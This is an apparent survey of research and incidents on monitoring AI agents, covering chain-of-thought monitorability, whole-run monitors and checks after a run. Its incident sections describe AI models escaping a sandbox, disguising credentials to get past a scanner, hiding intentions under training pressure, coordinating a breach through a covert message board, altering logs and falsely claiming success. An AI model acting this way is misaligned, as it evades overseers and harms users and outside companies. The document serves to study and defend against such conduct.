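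There is good evidence from 2025 for the premise that a monitor can understand the text. Models learn from human writing and tend to reason in ordinary language. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the reasoning of five models on hard problems they had solved correctly. It scored legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained every step needed to reach the answer). Legibility averaged between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum score, and coverage between 95% and 99%. The scores fell when the researchers scrambled the text or removed steps, so the rater was not simply giving everything high scores.

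These scores are weak evidence about easy harmful actions, because the researchers chose problems that require reasoning. They also don't rule out drift in later models. Davies and Bearman cite a 2026 incident report in which OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside its agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

A monitor may also understand the agent's reasoning and believe it when it is wrong. This risk led Anthropic to withhold the agent's prose from its permission classifier. Davies and Bearman therefore propose testing monitors on biased reasoning, including cases where the agent has convinced itself and is not trying to deceive anyone.

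### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published the main early evidence for reasoning monitors in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by making software tests pass without fixing the software. Monitors that read the model's reasoning caught reward hacking more effectively than monitors that saw only its actions.

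Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning reveals an intention to cheat can teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. If cheating still earns a high score, the model scores higher by continuing to cheat without writing about it. The developer then sees no sign of cheating in the reasoning and may conclude that the problem is solved.

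Guan and colleagues later rewarded obscure reasoning on purpose, to see whether their tests would notice. They trained two models about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini:

- One earned rewards for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became drastically shorter, and some consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". Its monitorability fell sharply.
- The other lost reward for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking. Its monitorability fell slightly, and in only one of 13 evaluations.

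The second result is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that a narrow mistake in training need not spoil all of a model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because the penalised topics rarely came up in training, so a penalty that applied more often could do more damage.

Pressure on the reasoning can also be indirect, and Korbak and colleagues give several examples. A penalty on length encourages the model to leave steps out. Training that makes answers look good can affect the reasoning too, because the same network produces both. Even using a monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks could, over many training runs, favour models whose flaws don't show in their reasoning. The researchers decline to recommend showing the full reasoning to all users, since developers might then feel pressure to make it look safe.

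It is less clear whether ordinary reinforcement learning reduces monitorability. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues followed two large OpenAI training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early on and then mostly held steady, though it dropped noticeably midway through the Codex run. They concluded that training at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but stressed that they had only two runs. The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version no longer includes that conclusion.

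Supervising a model's reasoning during training might make the model safer but its reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues accept that a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability. Anyone who trains an agent on a monitor's verdicts should still expect those verdicts to become less informative, and should keep a separate measure of misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the reasoning.

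### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour. It depends on both models. If the agent reasons clearly in French and the monitor knows no French, monitorability is low. Their suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, by the count in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and they divide it into three types:

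| Type | What the monitor must detect | Example | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input influenced the answer | A hint says a Stanford professor favours answer D | 6 |
| Process | Which route the model took to a correct answer | A question about a muon's speed has three accepted routes | 2 |
| Outcome-property | Whether the model did something that its output can confirm | A coding task's tests can pass only if the model cheats | 5 |

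The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone (the true negative rate, TNR):

g-mean² = TPR × TNR = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

For 20 harmful and 980 harmless runs, four monitors would score as follows:

| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | g-mean² |
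|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 (85%) | 49 (5%) | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 |
| B | 19 (95%) | 147 (15%) | 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 |
| Flags every run | 20 (100%) | 980 (100%) | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Flips a coin | 10 (50%) | 490 (50%) | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change when harmful runs become rarer, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it doesn't show what share of the alarms will be justified. A and B also get the same score, although B misses only a third as many harmful runs as A.

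Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because nobody can tell which particular answers the hint caused. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 25% of runs without the hint and in 85% with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 70.6%. A monitor that detects the hint's influence in at least 70.6% of those 85 answers gets a true positive rate (TPR) of 1. If it detects the influence in only 60% of them, its TPR is 0.60 ÷ 0.706, or 0.85. The overall true negative rate (TNR) is the geometric mean of the TNRs with and without the hint, so a monitor can't score well by doing well on only one of the two groups.

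Process evaluations have no reliable negative cases, because a model can use the right method and still get a wrong answer through an arithmetic mistake. The score is the share of correct answers for which the monitor finds an accepted route.

### What the evaluations found

Guan and colleagues compared monitors (usually GPT-5 Thinking) that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. On average, monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. But more text doesn't always help. During some of OpenAI's training runs, a few final answers contained passages that fooled the monitor and were apparently meant to impress the model doing the scoring.

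Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, so operators can choose the smaller model to make monitoring easier. This uses more computing and may lose a little capability, a tradeoff called a monitorability tax. Giving a weaker monitor more time to think also improved its results, and they improved faster when it could read the agent's reasoning.

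Follow-up questions also helped the monitor. After the agent had finished, the researchers asked it questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the agent's new reasoning. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's answer, evidently because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

In most of the outcome-property evaluations, low scores came mainly from false alarms, and monitors missed few cases of misbehaviour. The researchers did not adjust the monitors to a fixed false alarm rate on ordinary work, so these figures don't predict how many alarms a company would get. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made them better at reading other OpenAI models' reasoning.

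Critics of the suite object that only the outcome-property evaluations measure how well a monitor detects misbehaviour. A model may disclose that a hint influenced its answer or name the theorem it used, but neither result shows that a monitor would detect a plan to delete someone's database. Guan and colleagues reply that well-behaved models give researchers too few bad actions to study, and that results on neutral tasks correlate somewhat with results on misbehaviour. The correlation makes the neutral tests useful for spotting a general decline, but someone deciding whether to rely on a monitor should look at the outcome-property results first.

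Critics of those results found that a capable model can sometimes solve one of the "impossible" coding tasks honestly. The evaluation then counts the honest solution as cheating, and counts a monitor that correctly doesn't flag it as having missed a case of cheating.

### Monitorability in late 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. It had used Guan and colleagues' suite, with some additions, to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower at most reasoning lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning, and when it saw everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and answers. In two evaluations this was because its answers were more open about what had influenced them, but OpenAI doesn't consider all of the gains meaningful. Sol also served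 as the monitor and may have favoured its own reasoning over Astra's.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. In several evaluations, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. The gap remained in an evaluation of destructive actions, the kind of behaviour that matters most for a database cleanup. It also remained in one where a patient's opinion influenced Astra's diagnosis, while the reasoning presented the diagnosis as independent.

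OpenAI also tested how well the models could control their own reasoning when given instructions such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability makes a model's reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, though the model won't necessarily use it to mislead anyone. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade the reasoning directly. Avoiding such grading may therefore not be enough to keep a model's reasoning monitorable.

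According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to, though the company saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because its evaluations showed that Astra respects safety and security limits more often than Sol. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on tests of behaviour, and the reasoning has become less useful for checking whether that behaviour is genuine. OpenAI says it will not let this usefulness decline further beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

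Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning remains legible and informative. Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro once the developer accounted for length. Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1. In its recent system cards, the company still reports some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. Each company uses its own tests, so these statements can't be used to rank the models.

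### Proposals for disclosure

Davies and Bearman's proposal, updated in November 2026, asks developers to report five things with each major model:

| Condition for monitoring | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning | Full reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results of hint, alteration and paraphrase tests |
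| The monitor catches harm | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it |
| Reading it adds something | Results with the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both |

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish. All three companies fully disclose the comparison in the last row but only partly disclose the other four items. The figures come mostly from the companies' own private tests, so Davies and Bearman want outside evaluators to repeat the audit with deeper access.

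Other proposals from September 2026 focus on model design. Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps, and to have outsiders verify it. This would measure the first condition more directly than access to the text does, because a model can write out a lot of reasoning that it doesn't need. Shah and Dragan want developers who move away from written reasoning to show that their models can still be monitored as well as before.

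Disclosure alone may not change what companies release. OpenAI published Astra's decline and drew considerable criticism for it, but launched the model anyway. Customers can still use the information to decide how much to rely on an agent's reasoning before they give the agent access to their systems.

### Setting up a reasoning monitor

For the database cleanup, a workable procedure would be:

1. Find out whether the vendor supplies the full reasoning, a summary or nothing. If the full text isn't available, ask whether the vendor monitors it, as OpenAI does when Astra uses tools.
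2. Hold each deletion until the monitor has read the reasoning that led to it.
3. Give the monitor the user's request and the agent's actions along with the reasoning, and ask a specific question. "Does the agent mention any sign that someone uses this database?" is easier to answer reliably than "Is this safe?"
4. Treat missing reasoning as missing evidence. If the agent writes little or nothing before an irreversible action, send the action to a person who can check the facts, or run the agent at a higher reasoning setting.
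5. If something looks suspicious, pause the run, ask the agent a follow-up question and have the monitor read the new reasoning as well as the answer.
6. Test the monitor on runs where the correct verdict is known, with and without the reasoning. Repeat the test whenever the agent's model changes.

The comparison in the last step shows whether reading the reasoning is worth its cost. If it catches no more harmful deletions than monitoring the actions alone, the organisation should spend the money on another check. If it catches more, an alarm is a good reason to stop, but the absence of an alarm should never be enough to approve a deletion.

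## Monitoring the run as a whole

A check on single actions can be correct about each one and still miss harm done by the run as a whole. Suppose the agent in the database cleanup tries to delete the old snapshots of orders-test, and the action check blocks the deletion because nobody authorised it. The agent then looks up how long the cloud account keeps snapshots, which changes nothing. Next it shortens that period from 90 days to one. This is a common way to save storage costs, and anyone can quickly change the setting back. Overnight, the cloud service automatically deletes the old snapshots, so the agent has achieved what the check blocked without carrying out a deletion itself.

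A monitor that reads the whole run sees the actions and their results in order, so it can connect the refusal with the changed setting. The longer an agent works and the more persistent it is, the more such connections its run will contain.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes staff trials of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

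A sandbox should have prevented the submission, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem in private submissions, and it tried to retrieve their solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing so to get around the scanner. A monitor that read the whole run would have seen the blocked attempt, the explanation and the second attempt together.

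OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like these, which its existing evaluations had not captured. It then turned the failures into new tests. It had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It gave users a better view of long sessions and built a monitor that checks the run as a whole for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

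The user is a sensible first reviewer because they know what the task was supposed to involve. But they also want the task finished, and users of coding agents approve most requests. A second reviewer with no stake in the task would be a useful safeguard when the monitor flags a possible serious violation.

### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It does not report the miss rate, the false alarm rate or the number of environments. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so the test did not compare the old and new safeguards on identical actions. OpenAI developed the safeguards in response to known failures, so their performance on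 those failures is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind.

The severity ratings are open to question too. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared, connected to other machines belonging to its user, and tried without success to reach machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Neither case caused much harm, but in the second that was luck. If the cleanup agent issued a command to delete every database and the connection failed, the company should still treat that as a severe miss.

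OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. That is encouraging, though the company would rely partly on the same monitor to detect circumvention. OpenAI also said it had deliberately made the first version of the monitor conservative and was now tuning it to interrupt people less. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether this tuning makes the monitor miss more problems.

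### Monitoring a company's own coding agents

OpenAI already had a larger monitoring system for the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026, it reported that the system covered 99.9% of this internal traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and the chain of thought. The system sorted its alerts by severity and sent the more serious ones to people for review within 30 minutes.

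The monitor found agents disguising commands, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said the agents seemed too eager to complete the user's task and that it had seen no evidence of scheming or sabotage.

The 99.9% figure measures coverage, and a monitor can read every run and still miss most of the harm. OpenAI's evidence of accuracy was that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, along with other cases. Critics called this a low bar because employees report only what they notice. A better test would include runs designed to escape the monitor.

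Critics also objected that OpenAI used one of its own models to check agents built on closely related models, which could share the same faults or even cover for each other. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system accepted the concern but argued that the most powerful models should do most of the monitoring for now, since the main problem so far was agents fixated on completing the task. OpenAI also uses other monitors, including older models, to read the same runs, which helps to the extent that the older models make different mistakes.

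### How much an agent does before anyone responds

Suppose an agent takes four actions a minute, and the monitor raises an alert immediately after a harmful one. If a reviewer looks at the alert 30 minutes later, the agent has completed another 120 actions. In the cleanup, all six deletions would take 90 seconds. More generally:

further actions = agents × actions per minute × (minutes until the monitor reads + minutes until someone stops the run)

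Ten agents working at the same pace would complete 1,200 actions in those 30 minutes. Delays can be much longer. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

The first delay in the formula depends on how often the monitor reads the run, and reading more often takes more computation. If the monitor rereads the whole run after every action, it must process 125,250 action records over a run of 500 actions (1 + 2 + … + 500), unless it can reuse earlier computation. If it rereads the run only after every 50 actions, the total drops to 2,750 records. But a harmful action at the start of a batch then goes unread while the agent takes 49 more, which is about 12 minutes at four actions a minute.

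A first stage that uses little compute, like the one in auto mode, can reduce the total compute that monitoring needs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to reduce the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. For whole-run monitoring, the first stage needs some memory of the run, or it will miss the same sequences that a single-action check misses. It could keep a short list of refusals, credentials used and settings changed. In the cleanup, this list would show the refused snapshot deletion next to the shortened storage period.

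The second delay depends on what the monitor can do when it finds something. Suppose it flags the run just after the second of the six deletions:

| Monitor's response | What happens to the other four databases |
|---|---|
| Writes to a log | The agent deletes them; the log helps investigators later |
| Alerts a person while the run continues | The agent deletes them within a minute, probably before anyone opens the alert |
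| Pauses the run and alerts a person | They survive unless that person lets the agent continue |
| Ends the run automatically | They survive, but someone has to restart the work if the alarm was false |

A timely alert doesn't help if the person who receives it decides not to act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the breach. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

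Information about the message board also failed to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen an agent using such a board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

By late August, OpenAI had connected its reasoning monitors to automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an improvement because uncertainty now leads to a pause. Still, the agent can keep working while they investigate, and OpenAI says it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. A company whose agents can take irreversible actions can already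 have the monitor pause the run first and a person investigate afterwards.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that reads every action instantly and never makes a mistake cannot enforce every rule. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no knowledge of future steps. If P(σ) means that the run σ is acceptable, a rule must meet three conditions for the monitor to enforce it:

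1. The rule judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If a partial run τ is unacceptable, nothing the program does next can make it acceptable: ¬P(τ) implies ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ.
3. Any unacceptable run is already unacceptable after a finite number of steps: ¬P(σ) implies ¬P(σ[..i]) for some *i*, where σ[..i] is the first *i* steps.

Rules of this kind, called safety properties, require that some bad thing never happens. "The agent must never destroy both orders-test and its exported copy" is one example. To enforce it, the monitor has to remember which of them still exist:

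| What exists now | Agent requests deletion of the database | Agent requests deletion of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Database and copy | Allow | Allow |
| Database only | Stop | Nothing to delete |
| Copy only | Nothing to delete | Stop |

The monitor allows or blocks the same deletion command depending on what the agent did earlier. It can therefore allow either deletion by itself but stop the agent from completing the forbidden sequence.

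But a monitor cannot guarantee that something required will eventually happen. Suppose the agent blocks connections to search-test to prepare for deleting it, then discovers that a developer is using the database again. The agent must now restore access. However long it delays, it could still do so at the next step, so the monitor can never be sure that the agent has broken the rule. Stopping the run would make matters worse, because the agent could no longer restore the developer's access.

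Adding a deadline does not solve the problem. If the rule says that the agent must restore access within ten actions, the monitor can stop the run before the eleventh, but the database stays blocked. If the deadline is in minutes, the monitor can't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing after the agent is stopped. The company needs something other than the agent to restore access. It could make every block on connections expire after an hour, or let the monitor lift the block itself. Later theoretical work showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that Schneider's monitors cannot.

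Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor receives every relevant step. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, Schneider describes a rule that forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The rule works only if its author has identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones. In the Hugging Face incident, agents sent messages by writing them into the names of folders they created in a store of software packages.

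### When many agents communicate

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account of the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of runs.

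OpenAI had given each agent a task in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were probably impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the automated scoring worked.

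Each agent did only part of the work. One found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, and others used them to get deeper into the company's systems. Some agents specialised in coordinating the rest. A monitor assigned to one agent would have seen only that agent's contribution. The same thing could happen in the cleanup without any bad intentions. One agent, told to save storage, might delete the exported copy of orders-test, while another, told to remove unused databases, deletes the original. If each agent has its own monitor, both monitors see a harmless run. To enforce the rule about keeping one copy, a single monitor must follow both agents.

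Separate monitors can also misidentify the reason for an agent's actions. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the others. A monitor given only the agent's own task might classify such an experiment as a technical fault. Other agents left programs behind to send information to the board after their runs had ended. A monitor that stops at the final answer would miss those messages.

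Agents also accepted permission from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because nobody had authorised it to harm an outside company's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A monitor needs to know who wrote such a message, because it can look like a legitimate approval in the record of a single run.

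The incident does not show how often monitoring each agent separately fails, because OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on these evaluations. There was evidence for them to detect, since many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that Auto-review, the company's check on single actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These are OpenAI's own retrospective results, and the second is preliminary. The company had also used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitor detects this kind of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards.

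If OpenAI is right, separate monitors would have raised the alarm but might not have shown that hundreds of alarms had a common cause. Knowing that could well affect the response, because a person on call may dismiss one agent's odd behaviour as a minor fault but would find it harder to dismiss the same behaviour in 50 agents that are supposed to be isolated.

The investigation also offers some evidence on whether a model can reliably monitor related models. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about without questioning it. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change and gave it an innocent description, but Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When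 asked to review the case again, Sol suggested that its first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They didn't compare it with a model from another company, so the cause could be Sol's similarity to the agents or a more general tendency of models to go along with what they read.

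Agents may also interfere with the records that a monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool calls in about 7% of the records, where the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because Wijk and colleagues say they found the alterations in the records OpenAI gave them.

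A company can reduce its dependence on the agents' records by also monitoring the systems they use. For the cleanup, the cloud provider's log would show every deletion that reached the account, whatever the agent's own record shows, as long as no agent has a credential that can change the log. Grouping the entries by database would reveal when two agents are working on the same one, and an alert could flag any agent that reads a file written by another agent it should have no contact with. OpenAI's own warnings came from the systems its agents used. A security tool raised the June 27 alert, heavy agent traffic caused an outage of the package store on July 4, and an alert on July 19 about unusual use of the store's credentials finally exposed the agents' activity.

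## Evaluating the result afterwards

Once an agent has deleted the six databases and reported success, an evaluator can examine something that no earlier check could: the cloud account as the agent left it. Examining it can limit the damage and reveal what the earlier checks let through. The work starts before the run does:

1. Before the run, record the state of the account, including its databases, settings, permissions and exported copies.
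2. Afterwards, compare the account with that record and find the reason for every difference.
3. Run tests that the agent did not write and could not read.
4. Compare each claim in the agent's closing message with the cloud provider's log.
5. Examine a random sample of finished runs in full, along with every run that included an irreversible action.
6. Reverse what can be reversed, and keep the case open until delayed harm has had time to appear.

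In the running example, most of this procedure finds nothing wrong. The six databases that the user approved for deletion are gone, nothing else has changed, and the agent's message matches the log. A test that ran every team's reports against the remaining databases could catch the error, but only if someone thought to include a report that finance runs once a quarter. Anyone who thought of that report would probably have kept orders-test. In practice, the company learns of the mistake when the report fails, which could be almost three months after the deletion.

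This delay determines how long to keep backups. If the company discards exported copies after 30 days, it can't undo a mistake discovered on day 80. It should keep the copies for longer than the longest interval between uses of the data, which is a year for annual accounts. Someone should also ask the database owners after the end of the quarter whether anything is missing, because people may work around a failed report without telling whoever ran the cleanup.

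Sampling is a weak way to find rare errors. If a share *q* of finished runs contains an error that an inspector would recognise, a random sample of *n* runs has a 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of including at least one. If 1% of runs contain such an error, the chance is 39% for a sample of 50 and 95% for a sample of 300, so the fifth step adds to the sample every run with an irreversible action.

### Comparing the state before and after

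The benchmark *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses a strict form of this comparison for tasks in business software. Each task runs in an isolated environment, and a program lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. The task's author specifies in advance the type of each expected change, the table, the values of certain fields and the number of records. Any other change counts as a side effect, and the agent then scores zero even if it completed the request. In the cleanup, the agent would be expected to delete the six databases with the approved identifiers, along with their automated snapshots. Deleting a seventh database or shortening the storage period for backups would fail the comparison.

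A live account is harder to evaluate because colleagues and automated jobs also change it while the agent works. The agent should therefore have its own credential, so that the evaluator can use the provider's log to separate the agent's changes from all others.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, adds tests for things that should have stayed the same. Depending on the task, a program checks that a file still has the same hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), that folder permissions are intact, or that the agent has left no stray copies of data. In one task, the agent has to delete the YouTube entries from a browsing history. An agent that also deletes unrelated entries would pass a test that checks only whether the YouTube entries are gone.

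Even a complete comparison of the account before and after the agent's work cannot show what happened in between. An agent could give itself administrator rights, use them to read customer records and then give them up, leaving the account exactly as it was. It could also send a copy of a database to an outside server without changing anything in the account. The evaluator needs a log of the agent's actions to detect either. The comparison also doesn't cover systems that nobody thought to record, such as the finance team's reporting software.

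### False reports of success

An agent's closing message is poor evidence that the work is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program checks the outcome. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those (36%), for example by confirming a refund that did not exist. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

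A company that receives these messages doesn't know which runs failed, so it needs to know what share of the claims of success are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false (616 of 8,762).

In telecom tasks, false claims accounted for only 3% of failures, compared with almost half in airline and retail tasks. This may be because the simulated telecom customer could check the state of the service independently, but Advani had only one domain where the customer could do this.

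Asking another model to read the transcript did little good. Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's alarms were false, and it scored below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

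A program can check whether the six databases are gone by listing the ones that exist. Newer models may be better judges, but this check doesn't require judging a written account. Advani also suggests checking the state directly when the stakes are high.

### Successes that break a rule

An agent can reach the right result by forbidden means. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this corrupt success. The study tested three models on airline and retail requests from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark Advani used. A run counted as a clean success only if it passed the benchmark's own test and six further checks: that the agent had not broken company policy, misstated that policy, misreported data, claimed actions it had not taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left questions unanswered.

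| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes included a violation, depending on the model and domain. Someone choosing a model for retail by outcomes alone would prefer Mistral to Kimi, although Kimi has more successes without a violation.

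These rates reflect a strict standard, since an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does. GPT-5 checked the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 flagged and confirmed about 95% of the flags, but reading only flagged cases can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

A program can check some rules without a model's judgement. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases built from real ones in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care. The agent deals with insurers, clinics and suppliers, and it needs the patient's consent before sharing records. Whenever the agent acts, a program checks whether the agent has permission, whether it has confirmed the facts it relies on, and whether the case prohibits the action.

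Fourteen models reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a rule in 254 of those successes (28%). In 164 of the 254, they lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%. Opus therefore broke a rule in 36% of its successes, and Grok in 20%.

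Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two models a known valid route through each case. The share of clean successes rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. This suggests that agents can follow a proper procedure when they have one, which is a reason to write down how to get an owner's agreement before a cleanup.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the agent's changes with a list of what the user authorised:

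unauthorised changes = *W* \ (*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂)

Here *W* is the set of changes the agent made, *A*₁ contains those the user authorised, *A*₂ contains minor bookkeeping changes, and the backslash means "except". If the user authorised deleting six databases and the agent deleted seven, the seventh deletion remains.

In one benchmark, eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Some of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything and the goal counted as met automatically. Excluding those requests lowers the figure to 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often a real success includes an unauthorised change. Models with similar success rates could differ widely in how often they made such changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4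 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% respectively. A blinded audit supports the benchmark's verdicts, as human annotators reached a clear majority on 78 of them and agreed with 72.

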